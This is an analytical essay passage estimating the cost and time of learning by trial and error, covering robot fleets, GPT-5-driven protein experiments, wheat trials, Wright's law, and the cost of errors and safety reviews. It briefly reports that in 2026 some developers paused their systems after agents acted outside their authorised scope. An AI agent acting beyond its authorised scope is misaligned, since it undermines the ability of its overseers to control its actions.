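Estimating the price takes some guesswork. If each robot costs $100,000 and lasts three years, the fleet costs about $8,800 a day. One operator for every four robots, at $22 to $50 an hour, would add $4,200 to $9,600 for an eight-hour day. One operator for every robot would add $17,000 to $38,000. The run also used 48 cloud processors, which would cost about $700 at $2 an hour each. The total would be $14,000 to $48,000, or roughly $1.40 to $4.90 an attempt. Most of that range comes from the number of operators per robot, so software that could judge attempts and robots that could reset their own scenes would lower the cost most.

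These figures exclude the human demonstrations and corrections that came before the run. They also spread the price of the robots over three years, although the buyer has to pay the $9.6 million at the start. A single robot would need the same number of robot-hours and about as much labour, so using a fleet makes practice faster but not much cheaper.

### Six rounds of protein mixtures

GPT-5's protein experiments at Ginkgo took six rounds and about six months. Smith and colleagues do not divide that time between laboratory work and everything else, but the reactions themselves can account for little of it. They usually ran for 20 hours, so if all the plates in a round had run together, six rounds would have taken

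6 × 20 hours = 5 days

That is less than 3% of six months. The rest went on such things as preparing and dispensing liquids, queuing for machines, analysing results, buying new ingredients and fixing the process. When the laboratory was busy, some plates sat in the incubator for up to 30 hours.

The project's length depended mostly on the time from one round to the next. Running more reactions per round would not by itself have shortened the project, and might have lengthened it by giving the staff and machines more to do. A faster GPT-5 would have sped up only its own share of the work, as Amdahl's law implies. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, and at that pace all six would have taken four months. Ginkgo now gives outside customers results from its basic protein test in five to ten days. Six rounds at that speed would take one to two months.

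The cost is even less certain than the time. At Ginkgo's lowest list price of $39 a sample, 36,000 mixtures would cost $1.4 million. But each reaction used only 20 millionths of a litre, so about 150,000 of them come to three litres. At $1,676 a litre, the cost of the earlier record-holding recipe, the ingredients in the wells would cost about $5,000. Smith and colleagues say that materials cost more than staff in such laboratories. If so, much of the money probably goes on plates and on liquid that never reaches a reaction. The true cost is presumably between $5,000 and $1.4 million, a range too wide to be much use for planning.

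### One harvest a year

Suppose an agent is learning to grow winter wheat on an unfamiliar soil. It has to test 1,000 combinations of seed, sowing date and fertiliser in five rounds, and each round depends on the last harvest. With one harvest a year, this takes at least five years. If each field can test one combination a year, ten fields would need 100 years to test them all, so adding even a few fields would save many years. With 200 fields the tests would take five years, and adding more would save no time.

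Ten thousand fields could test 50,000 combinations on many kinds of soil, but that would still take five years.

Once there are enough fields, the number of rounds and the latency therefore matter most. Choosing the first trials well might cut five rounds to three. Latency is harder to reduce, but in Mexico in the 1940s the plant breeder Norman Borlaug got two generations of wheat a year by growing it at two sites with different seasons. That worked for breeding, but it would be less useful to a farmer who needs to know how a crop survives the winter in one particular place.

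### Learning curves

Ginkgo's laboratory ran 242 plates in about four months during the first three rounds, and 238 in two months during the last three. Part of the speed-up may be what economists call learning by doing. Kenneth Arrow's *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962) builds a theory of economic growth around the idea that people gain technical knowledge by producing things as well as by doing research. One of his examples was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour of work rose by about 2% a year for 15 years without significant new investment.

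Arrow also drew on the aircraft industry, where the engineer Theodore Wright had found a regular pattern in 1936. Each time the total number of aircraft built to a design doubled, the labour needed for one more fell by about the same percentage. The general form, now called Wright's law, is

cost of the Nth unit = cost of the first unit × N^(−b)

where b = −log₂(1 − learning rate), and the learning rate is the share by which cost falls with each doubling. A learning rate of 20% gives a b of about 0.32. Ten doublings bring total output to 1,024 units, and the cost falls to

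0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11% of what the first unit cost.

Early doublings come quickly because they need little output. The first takes one extra unit, the tenth takes 512, and the twentieth takes more than 500,000. A factory that makes 100 units a month would finish its tenth doubling in less than a year and its twentieth after about 870 years. An industry has to keep multiplying its output to keep costs falling at a steady rate each year.

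Robot practice could follow a similar pattern, though nobody has shown that it does. The 96-robot fleet could double its total attempts in one more day, but the next doubling would take two days and the one after that four. Ten doublings in all would take 1,023 days. If each doubling brought a similar improvement, the fleet would seem to learn very fast at first and then hardly at all, unless its owner kept adding robots.

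Falling costs are only indirect evidence of learning. Costs also fall because materials get cheaper, factories get bigger or firms buy better machines. Lower costs may also increase production, since a product that becomes cheaper for reasons other than learning will sell more. In a 2001 study of the Liberty ships, which American yards built at great speed in the Second World War, Peter Thompson found that new equipment explained much of the gain that economists had credited to learning.

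The same caution applies to machines. Hugging Face's *LeRobot Humanoid* (2026) describes a two-legged robot that can be built from about $2,500 of parts. Cheap hardware lowers the price of a trial, but it doesn't mean the robot has learned more. The cost of protein in the Ginkgo study also fell partly for reasons probably unrelated to what GPT-5 learned. Success rates on new tasks, or the number of trials a system needs to learn one, are better measures of knowledge than cost.

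### Permission to make mistakes

All four cases assume that somebody allows the trials. A system learning by trial and error will make mistakes, and their expected cost is

trials × chance of a harmful error × damage per error

A run the size of the phone-packing one would produce about 983 errors if one attempt in ten went wrong. At $1 each, they would add about $1,000 to the bill, but at $10,000 each they would add almost $10 million, hundreds of times the estimated cost of the whole run. For work near patients, traffic or valuable machinery, the cost of damage can therefore matter more than every other price in the model.

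Even when a company could afford the damage, it may be legally liable for injuries, and its insurer may insist that a person supervise every attempt. Safety rules often require evidence that a system is reliable before it may do the work it needs to practise to become reliable. Simulators and test sites only partly solve this problem.

Public tolerance can run out after a single accident. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from the company Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars across the country, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis in 2024. Human drivers kill people every day, and regulators don't respond by suspending all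 drivers. They have more reason to stop every copy of a driverless system after one accident, because the copies share faults as well as skills.

In 2026, some AI developers also paused training and tool use for their own systems after agents acted outside their authorised scope.

Even a short check can slow fast learners a great deal. If every new version of the coding agent needed a day's safety review before the next round, its 25 hours of learning would become

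50 × 24.5 hours ≈ 51 days

The same review would add only five days to the five years of wheat trials. A company could cut the coding agent's total to about six days by reviewing it only every tenth round, but a dangerous change could then go unnoticed for up to ten rounds. That risk may be acceptable for an agent confined to a copy of the company's software, but it would be much harder to defend for one that can change the live system.
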